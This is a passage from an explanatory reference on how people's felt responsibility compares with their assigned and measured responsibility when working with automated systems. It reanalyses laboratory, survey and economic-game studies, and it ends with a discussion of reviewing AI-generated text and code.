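Most workplaces have too few managers for average ratings to mean much, so it is better to report each manager's rating with the reason for it, as Douer and colleagues did. It is also better to give each manager several scenarios that differ in only one respect. One scenario should replace the machine with a human colleague who gives the same advice and is wrong equally often. If a manager blames the inspector more for trusting the machine than for trusting the colleague, the inspector's duty and influence cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both scenarios.

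## Putting the results on one scale

The measured share of responsibility is a percentage, but students rated how responsible they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. Subtracting one from the other requires converting the ratings first, and the choice of conversion can determine whether a gap appears. Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments are a good worked example because they provide an ideal share, a measured share and an average rating for each of six conditions.

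### From a rating to a percentage

The simplest conversion sets the lowest possible rating to 0% and the highest to 100%. A seven-point scale has six steps above its lowest point, so

Felt share = (score − 1) / 6

On a scale from 1 to 7, an average rating of 2.5 becomes (2.5 − 1) / 6, or 25%. Dividing the rating by 7 would be a mistake, because the lowest possible answer would then count as 14% rather than 0%.

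The felt scores below are the average ratings of the three statements about using the machine. The felt shares and the gaps are this reference's calculations.

| Eyesight and machine | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt score (1–7) | Felt share | Measured minus felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | | |
| Poor eyesight, poor machine | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 55% | 22 points |
| Poor eyesight, good machine | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 25% | 21 points |
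| Good eyesight, poor machine | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 65% | 20 points |
| Good eyesight, good machine | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 48% | 12 points |
| *Second experiment* | | | | | |
| Poor eyesight, good machine, over-cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 | 53% | 32 points |
| Poor eyesight, good machine, normal | 12% | 43% | 2.3 | 22% | 21 points |

The felt share is lower than the measured share in every condition, by 21 points on average. Douer and Meyer's later experiment with observers repeated the first two conditions and produced gaps of 23 and 24 points, so the result is stable. At face value, the students felt much less responsible than they were, yet Douer and Meyer concluded from the same averages that students judged their own contribution quite accurately.

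### How normalising removes the gap

Douer and Meyer normalised both sets of averages before comparing them. The usual method is to subtract the mean of all the conditions and divide by the standard deviation, which shows how far each condition lies above or below the average for that measure. This turns the four measured shares in the first experiment into 0.7, −1.4, 1.2 and −0.5, in the order of the table, and the four felt scores into 0.5, −1.6, 1.1 and 0.0. The two sets are close. But if every student had given a rating one point lower, the normalised scores would be the same, while the gaps in the table would all be 17 points wider.

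The second experiment had only two conditions, and any two different numbers become −1 and +1 when normalised in this way. The measured shares of 43% and 85% do, and so do the felt scores of 2.3 and 4.2. Scores of 2.3 and 2.4 would have done so too. The 2020 version of the paper reports that the normalised values were identical and takes this as a sign of accurate judgement, but the match confirms only that both averages were higher with the over-cautious machine. (Stretching each set to run from 0 to 1, another common method, would also force a match.)

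Normalising can show whether felt responsibility rises and falls with people's actual contribution, but it removes the information needed to tell whether they feel too much or too little. Converting to percentages keeps that information but requires a stronger assumption.

### What the percentages assume

Subtracting a felt share from a measured one makes sense only if 0% and 100% mean the same thing on both scales. *Percentage of possible score range* (2024), a note on comparing health questionnaires, raises this objection to the conversion. The assumption may hold for some ability tests, where 0% means no correct answers and 100% means all correct answers, but the lowest and highest scores on two questionnaires rarely describe the same two states.

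The tops of the two scales don't match either. A student gets the top felt score, a 7, by saying that he never used the light. But an inspector with good eyesight who ignores the good machine has a ResQu share of 77%, not 100%, because he and the light often agree. If a 7 stands for 77% in that condition, the felt share falls from 48% to 37% and the gap grows from 12 points to 23, about the same as in most of the other conditions.

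The middle of the scale has a similar problem. An inspector with poor eyesight and an equally poor machine might reasonably say he relied on both equally and give himself a 4, which converts to 50%. His share would be 69% even if he used the machine perfectly. The conversion would show a 19-point gap even though he had misjudged nothing.

At the bottom of the scale, a student can agree "very much" that he relied more on the machine than on himself and still overrule it fairly often. All three mismatches could make a felt share differ from a measured one, and the last two would tend to make the felt share lower. Much of the 21-point average gap may come from the conversion, so the gap is weak evidence that the students felt less responsible than they should have.

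A researcher could check this by calibrating the questionnaire, an untested method suggested here. One group of participants would copy the light for 50 items, another would ignore it, and both would then rate the same three statements. Each group's average ratings would show which scores correspond to a share of 0% and which to the share of someone who ignores the light.

Asking people for a percentage removes the need to convert their ratings, but the percentage still measures something different from the ideal share. Several of the dairy employees surveyed by Douer and colleagues gave the operator 100% where the ideal share was zero. The two numbers differ by 100 points, but the rating is a judgment of how far someone should answer for a loss, while the share measures how poorly an alert predicts a choice.

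Nyilasy and colleagues labelled only the ends of their responsibility sliders, but on some of their autonomy sliders they also labelled the midpoint, 50, as "equal". A labelled midpoint makes answers easier to interpret, but it doesn't make them match the ResQu scale, on which a person evenly matched with an automated system does not necessarily score 50%.

The ratio between two changes in a score doesn't depend on where the ends of the scale lie, because converting every score along the same straight line leaves that ratio unchanged. Replacing the poor machine with the good one lowered the felt score by 1.8 points for students with poor eyesight and by 1.0 for those with good eyesight, a ratio of 1.8. The measured share fell by 31 and 25 points, a ratio of about 1.2. Relative to students with good eyesight, those with poor eyesight therefore reported a bigger change in their role than their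 choices show.

### What the correlations show

Douer and Meyer found correlations of 0.98 between ideal and measured shares and 0.94 between measured shares and felt scores, but these don't show that the figures agree in size. *Strategies to enhance graphic and results interpretation of a regression-based approach*, a guide to comparing laboratory methods, gives an example in which one method's readings are always exactly double the other's, yet their correlation is 1.

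For the ideal and measured shares, the best-fitting line, by this reference's calculation, is

Measured share = 37 + 0.58 × ideal share

with both shares in percentage points. When the ideal share rises by 10 points, the measured share rises by only about 6. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* illustrates a similar pattern with two raters. One overestimates low values and underestimates high ones compared with the other, and their scores still have a correlation of 0.94.

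The line also fits the experiment with observers reasonably well. It predicts measured shares of 77% and 44% for the inspectors, and the actual shares were 81% and 49%. It also predicts a measured share of 37% for people whose ideal share is zero, but this is an extrapolation, because the lowest ideal share in the experiments was 12%. It would be rash to apply that prediction to the dairy. The operator there said that obeying the alert was customary, which suggests a share well below 37%.

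Felt and measured shares have a lower correlation than measured and ideal shares, but the gap between them varies less, ranging from 12 to 32 points compared with −2 to 34. Correlation is the wrong statistic for deciding which pair agrees better in size.

The correlations are also imprecise, because each is based on only six pairs of averages. If the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.94 would run from about 0.56 to 0.99. That interval overstates the precision, because each group of 30 students supplied two of the pairs.

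The correlations also don't describe individual students, because they are calculated from averages. If someone shuffled the felt scores among the 30 students in each condition so that everyone got another student's rating, the six averages would stay the same and the correlation would still be 0.94, even though no student's rating would be based on what that student did.

By this reference's calculation, the felt scores also correlate at 0.98 with the *ideal* shares, slightly higher than their 0.94 correlation with what the students did. With six points, that difference means little. But nobody had told the students their ideal shares, so a high correlation does not require knowing the quantity. Students could have produced all of these correlations by noticing which machine was better and how well they themselves could see, without keeping track of their own choices.

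### Two questions with opposite answers

Whether people appear to feel too much or too little responsibility can depend on which question the analyst uses. In the first experiment, students with poor eyesight and the good machine averaged 2.5 on the statements about using the machine and 4.3 on the statement that a human "remains responsible" when using it. These averages convert to 25% and 55%. The measured share was 46%, so the students appear to have felt too little responsibility by the first measure and too much by the second.

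The two questions differ both in wording and in whom they concern, so the 1.8-point difference could come from either change or from both.

The wording of a question can by itself greatly affect the result. Faas and colleagues used a seven-point scale for all their questions about the simulated drone, but the number of available actions affected some answers much more than others. The test statistic, which grows as the groups' answers move apart, was 99 for the operator's moral responsibility, 59 for causality and 19 for knowledge.

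The experiment with observers kept the wording constant and changed only the person doing the rating. The two groups' average ratings of the inspectors differed by at most 0.6 points, much less than 1.8, which is weak evidence that wording mattered more in the earlier experiment. But the observers had watched a particular person for 200 items, while the students in the earlier experiment judged an unnamed human in their own position. To separate the two factors, a study would need to include the missing questions, such as "I remain responsible for the classification process", and ask everyone all of them.

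In the 2019 version of their laboratory paper, Douer and Meyer compared the raw ratings in the first experiment and reported that students always considered another person more responsible than themselves. In the 2020 version, they concluded instead that students rated another person's responsibility as similar to their own. Douer and colleagues cite the 2019 finding in the dairy study and treat the managers' harsh ratings as a further case of it.

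Normalising seems to explain the reversal. In the second experiment, students gave themselves 2.3 with the normal machine and 4.2 with the over-cautious one. They gave "a human" 4.0 and 5.2, which is 1.7 points and 1.0 point higher. The 2020 version calls the normalised averages identical, as they had to be with only two conditions. The evidence therefore supports neither conclusion. The earlier version attributes the difference to who is being judged, though it may come from the wording, and the later version compares the ratings only after normalising has removed the difference. Anyone who cites the laboratory study for a difference between judging oneself and judging others should say which version they mean and mention the change of wording.

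### Reporting a gap

A reader can check a reported gap only if the report includes the original figures and every step between them. This example uses the second experiment's normal machine:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Makes every accept-or-reject choice (a category, with no percentage) |
| Ideal share | 12%, for someone who knows the error rates |
| Measured share | 43%, the average for 30 students over their last 50 choices; standard error 4 points |
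| Felt score | 2.3 out of 7; standard error 0.16 |
| Question | Three statements about one's own use of the machine, rated after seeing all results |
| Conversion | (2.3 − 1) / 6 = 22%, assuming that 1 means no contribution and 7 means a full one |
| Gap | Felt share 21 points below measured share, give or take about 10 |
| Result with another question | "A human remains responsible": 4.0, or 50%, which is 7 points above measured share |

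Douer and Meyer label the figures of 4 points and 0.16 as standard deviations, but the results of their significance tests are possible only if these are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average. The standard deviations between students were about five and a half times larger, or roughly 22 points for the measured share and 0.9 points for the rating. Taken literally, the labels would mean that the students had behaved almost identically.

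The margin of 10 points is this reference's estimate and assumes that a student's measured share and rating are unrelated. The margin would be smaller if students who contributed more also felt more responsible, and larger if they felt less responsible. An analyst with the raw data can avoid the assumption by calculating each student's gap first and then reporting the average and the spread. The margin covers only chance variation between students. Repeating the calculation with at least one other plausible meaning for the ends of the scale would show how much the result depends on the conversion.

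The analyst should also plot the individual gaps. *Metrology in Bioelectrical Impedance Analysis (BIA)*, a guide to measuring body composition, recommends a Bland–Altman plot, in which each dot shows the difference between two measurements against their average. Here, each dot would be one inspector. If the dots form a level band about 20 points from zero, everyone's rating is lower by a similar amount, and the analyst should suspect the conversion or the wording before concluding that people misjudge themselves. If the band slopes, the gap depends on how much people contribute, and a single average would be wrong for those at both ends.

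## Finding out why felt responsibility departs from the assignment

Several things can lead an inspector to feel more or less responsible than his contract makes him. He may think the light is so good that his own choices hardly matter, or see it as a mere tool that leaves the whole decision to him. He may want to protect himself from blame, or he may not expect anyone to ask him for an explanation. Each cause calls for a different remedy, so an analyst who has ruled out problems of wording and conversion still has to find out which cause applies.

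### How good the machine seems

The students in Douer and Meyer's two laboratory experiments had the same duty whichever machine they used, yet their felt responsibility changed with the machine. Douer and Meyer investigated why with *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into the routes it takes. If a change of machine lowers a student's measured share by a points, and each point of measured share goes with b points of felt responsibility, the effect through the measured share is a × b. The rest of the total effect must take another route.

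The measured share alone accounted for 32% of the effect in the first experiment and about half in the second. Douer and Meyer then added the students' ratings of how well the machine, and they themselves, could tell good items from defective ones. The percentages below are this reference's, worked out from the published coefficients:

| Route to felt responsibility | First experiment | Second experiment |
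|---|---|---|
| Rating of the machine's ability | 36% | 71% |
| Measured share | 20% | 21% |
| Rating of one's own ability | 15% | 2% |
| None of these | 29% | 6% |

The rating of the machine therefore carried half of the indirect effect (the part that ran through any of the three routes) in the first experiment and about three quarters in the second. In the first experiment, the uncertainty is too large to rank it firmly above the students' actual contribution. The 95% intervals for the two routes were 0.12 to 0.30 and 0.01 to 0.23, which overlap a good deal. In the second experiment they did not overlap. (Douer and Meyer describe all their coefficients as fully standardized, but those in the second experiment imply a total effect of about 2.2, and a fully standardized total effect of a single cause cannot exceed 1. The percentages don't depend on the units.)

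In the second experiment, students seem to have judged a machine's ability by how often its light was right, not by how well it could tell items apart. Both machines had a sensitivity of 2.3, but students rated the normal one's ability 5.9 out of 7 and the over-cautious one's 3.6. By this reference's calculation, the light was right for 87% of items on the normal setting and 61% on the over-cautious one.

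Douer and Meyer controlled which machine each student used, so we can be confident that the machine caused the change in felt responsibility, but they did not control what students thought of it. A student who noticed that he kept copying the light might have concluded that the machine was good, in which case his opinion of it would result from how he saw his own role. The questions also overlap. One question was whether the machine could distinguish good items from bad, and another, which makes up a third of the felt score, was whether the student could have done about as well without it. Anyone who agrees with the first has a reason to disagree with the second.

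By contrast, the analysis underestimates how much of the effect the measured share explains, because the share is calculated from only 50 choices and so varies by chance. If half of the variation among students in the same condition were noise, the measured share would account for about 64% of the effect in the first experiment instead of the estimated 32%.

The analysis shows that felt responsibility followed students' opinion of the machine at least as closely as the log of their choices, but it doesn't show that changing the opinion would change the feeling. A laboratory could test this by giving everyone the same machine and telling a random half that it is the newest model and the other half that it is the oldest. If the two groups felt differently responsible but used the light in the same way, the opinion would have an effect of its own. If their logs differed too, the difference in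 felt responsibility might reflect what they did.

### Whether the machine seems free to choose

Working with a good machine made the students feel less responsible. Nyilasy and colleagues describe an effect in the other direction, in which people accept more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human colleague. They attribute this to people seeing the AI as lacking *autonomy*, or freedom to choose its own actions.

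Their four online studies, from April 2026, had 1,801 participants. The bank scenarios described earlier never said which member of the team had made the mistake. Higher slider scores put more of the responsibility on the person rated and less on the partner:

| Study | Person rated | The team's error | Beside an AI | Beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The participant | Discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 |
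| 2 | Another employee | Falsified client data | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | The participant | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | The participant | Discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | Another employee | Discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |

(The paper gives the 64.6 as 65.6 in one table, but the lower figure fits its other results.)

The difference appears in all six comparisons, and it was about as large for the trivial filing error as for the falsified data. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses and analyses, so they could have chosen an analysis after seeing the data. That matters most for study 1, where the evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.036), and much less for the later studies, where the differences were larger and the evidence far stronger. The researchers have also published their data and code.

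The difference is harder to interpret, because a slider that divides responsibility between two parties can move when only one party's responsibility changes. Suppose that participants rating each party separately would give themselves 50 with either partner, but would give a colleague 72 and an AI 54. Their own share of the total would rise from 41% with the colleague to 48% with the AI, as it did in study 1, even though they felt no more responsible.

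Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. In study 1, the standard deviation of their answers was 33 with an AI partner and 24 with a colleague. Answers spread evenly along the whole slider would have a standard deviation of 29, so many participants with an AI partner must have chosen positions near the ends. Some apparently took nearly all the responsibility, and others gave nearly all of it to the AI.

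In study 2, participants also used sliders to divide autonomy between the two members. They gave the human about 71 when the other member was an AI and 53 when it was a colleague. In the mediation analysis, this difference in autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference in responsibility, or 44%. But participants were judging another employee, so the study cannot explain why people accept responsibility themselves. They also rated autonomy after responsibility, and may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to match.

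Nyilasy and colleagues tested two other explanations and rejected both. People with an AI partner did not feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and those who did feel threatened accepted less responsibility. In study 4, participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, with average ratings of about 3.6 out of 7 for the AI and 4.6 to 5.0 for the colleague, but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility. However, the results for autonomy and mind are not quite comparable, because the autonomy questions used the same kind of two-ended slider as the responsibility questions, while the mind questions asked for a rating of the partner alone. If some participants tended to move every slider towards the human, this would create a link between responsibility and autonomy but not mind.

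A stronger test would vary the AI's freedom directly, by telling some participants that the AI may approve loans by itself and others that it may only recommend. All of them would rate each party separately. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest similar research, and expect the effect to shrink or reverse if the AI has broad authority. For now, their result applies most directly to people imagining a joint failure with no clear decision-maker. It applies less directly to the factory inspector, who always makes the final decision and has something to lose.

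### Sharing a choice with a machine

In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) asked 399 people in Germany to play a game for real money. A player called the dictator chose between an equal split, which gave everyone €10, and an unequal one, which gave the dictator €12 and a recipient €2. The recipient had no say. Some dictators decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second dictator, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it.

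In a third version, a computer chose on behalf of the second dictator, who still received the money. Participants knew that the computer picked each option as often as a randomly selected human dictator had in an earlier session, so they could expect the same behaviour from it as from a person. Before learning the result, dictators rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100.

Dictators who decided alone rated their responsibility 14 points higher than those who shared the decision with a person. Sharing it with a computer instead of a person made little difference. The average rating was 2 points lower, with a 95% interval from 9 points lower to 4 points higher. By subtraction, dictators with a computer partner felt about 16 points less responsible than those who decided alone. Feelings of guilt and the choices dictators made hardly differed.

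Dictators with a computer partner felt 19 points more responsible for the second dictator's income. Kirchkamp and Strobel had predicted that dictators would feel more responsible with a computer, and they count this result as support. But the second dictator in that version was a bystander who could not protect his own income, so dictators may have been responding to his helplessness rather than to the computer.

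This is a better test of felt responsibility than the bank scenarios, because the choices had consequences and each rating was independent of the others. It rules out a rise of more than about 4 points in responsibility for the outcome, at least when the machine is simple and as predictable as a person. A machine that is much more capable, or that nobody understands, might have a different effect.

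A Japanese experiment found much the same after a disappointing result. Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had 48 people play ten rounds of a money game with a human, a robot and a computer in turn. The researchers told them, falsely, that people earned 500 yen on average, and arranged the partner's choices so that they always earned less. Participants then rated themselves and the partner separately from 1 to 7:

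| | Human | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was responsible | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| My partner was responsible | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| I was the cause | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| My partner was the cause | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

None of the four ratings differed significantly between partners. But if participants had divided the causation on a slider in the same proportions as their ratings, the person's share would have been about 50% with a human, 60% with a robot and 58% with a computer, by this reference's calculation. That shift is about as large as the one Nyilasy and colleagues found, and at least half of it here comes from lower ratings of the machine. Kawai and colleagues caution that Japanese people tend to blame themselves for failures, so the ratings might differ elsewhere.

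People may also avoid handing a decision to a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2016) in which participants could delegate a choice affecting someone else either to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had behaved. Only 27% chose the algorithm. Observers gave larger rewards to participants who had delegated to a person, whatever the outcome. Someone who expects that reaction has a reason to keep a decision or give it to a colleague, even if delegating it to a machine would not make them feel more responsible.

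### Protecting oneself, and seeing a mind in the machine

*Self-serving attribution* is the habit of taking credit for success and blaming something else for failure. If inspectors do this with a machine, they should feel more responsible after a good week than after a bad one, even if they used the light the same way in both weeks.

Evidence for the self-serving pattern is mixed. Dong and Bocian (2024) found it when people made decisions jointly with an AI, according to Joo (2024) in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*. Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, did not find it clearly. They sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a navigation app, then told them at random that they had come 1st or 68th out of 74. The winners did not claim significantly more control than the losers (p = 0.06), although less sociable students did claim more after winning. With so few participants,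 the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. The question about the students' own role, "I felt that I had control over the game process", also does not mention responsibility.

Randomly assigning the result, as Jia and colleagues did, is nevertheless the right design, because otherwise an analyst cannot separate self-protection from an accurate judgement that one did badly. An earlier experiment by Moon and Nass (1998), which Kirchkamp and Strobel summarize, suggests that the kind of machine matters too. People who felt dissimilar to a computer blamed it for failure and took the credit for success, while those who felt similar to it did the reverse.

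People might also shift blame onto a machine that seems to have a mind. Joo tested this with stories about real kinds of AI wrongdoing. In one experiment, some participants read about a nameless program and others about an AI with a name, a dog and a favourite film. They rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. The humanlike AI received more blame than the nameless program (3.0 against 2.4), but the company received no less when the AI was humanlike (6.0 against 5.6, not a significant difference).

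When participants in another experiment had to divide 100% of the responsibility, the AI's share rose from 6% to 10% and the company's fell from 29% to 23%. Joo interprets this as a sign of scapegoating but advises caution because the pattern depends on the measure. The statistical evidence is also weak, since the drop in the company's share is significant (p = 0.045) only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The separate ratings are better evidence, and they showed no such drop.

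Kawai and colleagues found that participants who thought the robot could plan and remember blamed it less for the poor result, apparently because they doubted that such a capable partner had caused it. Participants who thought the robot could feel held it more responsible. A single score for how much of a mind people saw in the robot would have combined these opposite relationships. The findings are correlations among 48 people, and they concern the participant's responsibility relative to the robot's, so they don't show that a more human-looking machine makes its users feel less responsible.

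### Why the findings seem to conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the machine with different alternatives:

| Study | Machine compared with | Question | The person's own responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douer and Meyer | A less useful machine | How much one used it | Lower |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Deciding alone | Separate rating | Lower |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | A human partner | Separate rating | About the same |
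| Kawai and colleagues | A human partner | Separate rating | About the same |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human partner | Split with the partner | Higher |

Working with a partner, whether human or machine, lowers felt responsibility compared with deciding alone, much as AI recommendations did for the military cadets described earlier. Replacing a human partner with a machine seems to change people's view of the partner more than their view of themselves. A slider that divides responsibility between the person and the partner records this change as a larger share for the person. An employer should therefore expect an inspector who used to work alone to feel less responsible when given a machine, but should not expect him to feel more responsible when a machine replaces his colleague.

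The wording of the questions explains some of the remaining difference between felt and assigned responsibility. The students' statements were about using the machine, and a question about duty might have given a different result.

How the outcome affects felt responsibility is the least understood part. Kirchkamp and Strobel asked people about responsibility before anyone knew the result, whereas the bank scenarios and the Japanese game asked after a bad one. People can start protecting themselves from blame only once something has gone wrong, so self-protection may have affected some of these studies and not others. An experiment could separate the causes by having people work alone, with a human or with a machine, randomly assigning a good or bad result, and asking for separate ratings before and after the result.

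### What accountability changes

The assignment may also affect what people feel and do. Researchers have tested this by making people answerable for their work with a machine, usually to see whether being answerable reduces *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it.

In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of people and reported a benefit among those who perceived themselves as accountable. That perception is a feeling, not an assignment, and a conscientious person might feel accountable and check carefully whether or not anyone had told them to. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) later assigned accountability in an experiment and found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of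 their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites this experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that there is little research on the subject.

*What* people must answer for probably matters. An inspector has a reason to copy the light if he must justify how many parts he handles per hour, and a reason to examine the parts himself if he must justify individual decisions.

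*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* reports a newer experiment in which people worked alongside an AI partner. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more resources with the AI and took longer over decisions. They did worse at their own part of the task, while their AI partners did better. They felt no better prepared to justify their decisions than people who did not expect to be asked, though feeling prepared to justify a decision is different from feeling responsible for it.

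Reminding people that they are responsible may not make them check an automated system more carefully. When people used an AI-supported dashboard to select job applicants, those who had read that the system could make errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those who had read that they were responsible for the decision did not. The warning about errors gave people a reason to check, whereas the reminder only repeated a duty they probably knew they had.

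Accountability could even make a good machine less useful. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla reason in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people examine advice more critically when they have to answer for the decision, and that an algorithm's known errors may then count against it more than a human adviser's would. If so, an inspector with poor eyesight who already overrules an accurate light too often would do so even more when held accountable.

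### Choosing what to change

An employer who wants to close the gap between felt and assigned responsibility can change the person's duty, control or available information. The right choice depends on what the person could contribute, so the employer should first calculate the person's ideal share of responsibility.

Suppose an inspector with good eyesight works with a poor machine but has stopped looking at the parts. He could contribute a great deal, but he feels responsible for very little. He needs to know how often the machine's light is wrong, and having to explain a few randomly chosen decisions to a supervisor each week would give him a reason to use that knowledge. The log should show whether he has started to look. If he reports feeling more responsible but his errors stay the same, the employer has changed only how responsible he feels.

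If an inspector with poor eyesight and a good machine lies awake over returned parts, learning how few of the machine's mistakes he could ever catch may relieve him and stop him overruling the light so often. Some of that benefit would be lost if his contract still made him answer for every part. The employer should therefore also narrow his duty to something he can do, such as reporting obvious damage or a machine that has started to drift.

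An inspector who has two seconds to do a five-second check needs more time or a duty that can be done in two seconds, because neither information nor accountability will help him finish the check.

If the employer changes everything at once, nobody will know which change worked. In a trial, the analyst could randomly assign each inspector to receive the error rates or not, to have decisions reviewed or not, and to work at the normal or a slower speed. This gives eight combinations, and the analyst can judge each change by comparing the half of the inspectors who received it with the half who did not. For each inspector, the analyst should record felt contribution, felt duty, the measured share and the number of mistakes. If the error rates reduce mistakes and the reviews raise only felt duty, the employer should give inspectors the error rates and would need some other reason to keep the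 reviews.

### Approving text and code that a machine wrote

Writers and programmers now often approve work that a machine produced almost entirely. They may have only chosen the goal and accepted the result. In *Owning what one did not make*, an analysis of authorship, Hong, Li and colleagues (October 2026) distinguish *felt answerability*, a user's sense of having to explain and stand behind the output, from the duties to check, approve and release it. Ordinary talk about "my work" does not distinguish them. The duties belong to the role, so a user keeps them however distant the work feels. A manager who approves an email drafted by a secretary is in the same position.

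Hong and colleagues predict that people who have had more influence over the content will feel more answerable for it, even when their knowledge, authority and duties are the same. They expect this link to be stronger if users see the AI as an intentional contributor, because users with little influence can then regard the AI as the source. This second prediction draws on an experiment by Ciardo and colleagues (2020), in which people who attributed intentions to a robot felt less agency themselves. No study has yet tested either prediction directly. To test the main one, researchers could let half the participants choose a generated report's argument and revise its passages, then have all participants approve the same report under the same written duty.

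Draxler and colleagues (2024), whose work Hong and colleagues discuss, found that people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. A byline is therefore poor evidence that the person named feels ownership of the text.

Programmers often describe their responsibility for generated code in strong terms. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) collects public statements by well-known developers. Armin Ronacher writes that AI does not own the code and that he still reviews every line and carries the responsibility for how it runs. Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. But another developer in the collection admits to no longer reading most of the code. Because these are prominent people's statements about how one ought to work, they are better evidence of what programmers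 think their duty is than of how responsible an ordinary programmer feels when busy.

Surveys and interviews suggest that software professionals are cautious with generated code but sometimes use it unchanged for convenience. In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), 83% of those surveyed said they used generated code as a starting point and modified it, while 36% said they sometimes pasted it in directly, often for simple or repetitive tasks. Most were reluctant to put generated code into live products without human review. Two of the early adopters interviewed for *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025) said they checked generated code more closely than code written by people. One participant missed knowing how and why the code was produced, and would have felt better receiving it with the prompt.

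Working with a machine apparently made these developers feel more of a duty to check the code. This need not contradict the finding that students felt less responsible when they worked with a good machine. The developers doubted the code and were talking about their duty, whereas the students trusted the machine and their scores reflected how much they had used it. If people's opinion of the machine matters as much as Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests, developers may become less vigilant as the code improves, even though their duty stays the same.

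The person who approves the code may also lack the means to judge it. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that reviewers accept changes without seeing the model's reasoning, and that teams distribute review effort without regard to risk. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), based on a survey of developers, adds that because AI tools now write code, find its defects and propose fixes, it is becoming less clear who has the authority to evaluate the code, even though people stay formally accountable. Some respondents expected that they would need to "review the AI review".

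In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a model inserts a division by zero into a university's enrolment program and a developer who is not paying close attention approves the change. The program crashes and a student cannot enrol. The developer neither wrote nor noticed the error, but had a duty to check the code. Camargo also wants to examine the review and release process, the software that coordinates the model and the organization that runs the service. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a review of earlier research, recommends that organizations require developers to disclose AI-assisted work, and that organizations define who owns that work, who must review it and how to trace it. Such rules make the assignment clear, but a named reviewer still needs enough time and information to do the review.

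The ResQu formula does not help measure what that reviewer contributes. A coding agent in effect shows a green light for every change it submits, and because the light never varies, it cannot predict which changes a developer will reject. A developer who rejects one change in a hundred would therefore score 100%, even if he chose it carelessly.

A more useful method, proposed here, is to plant known faults in a sample of code changes that will never reach the live product, then count how many the reviewer finds at normal working speed and how many with unlimited time. Suppose a reviewer rates his duty at 7 out of 7 and finds two of ten planted faults at normal speed but eight with unlimited time. He already accepts the duty and has the skill, so reminding him of his responsibility would achieve little. Smaller changes or more time to read them would probably help. If he found only two with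 unlimited time, the team would need a different reviewer or a better way of testing the code.
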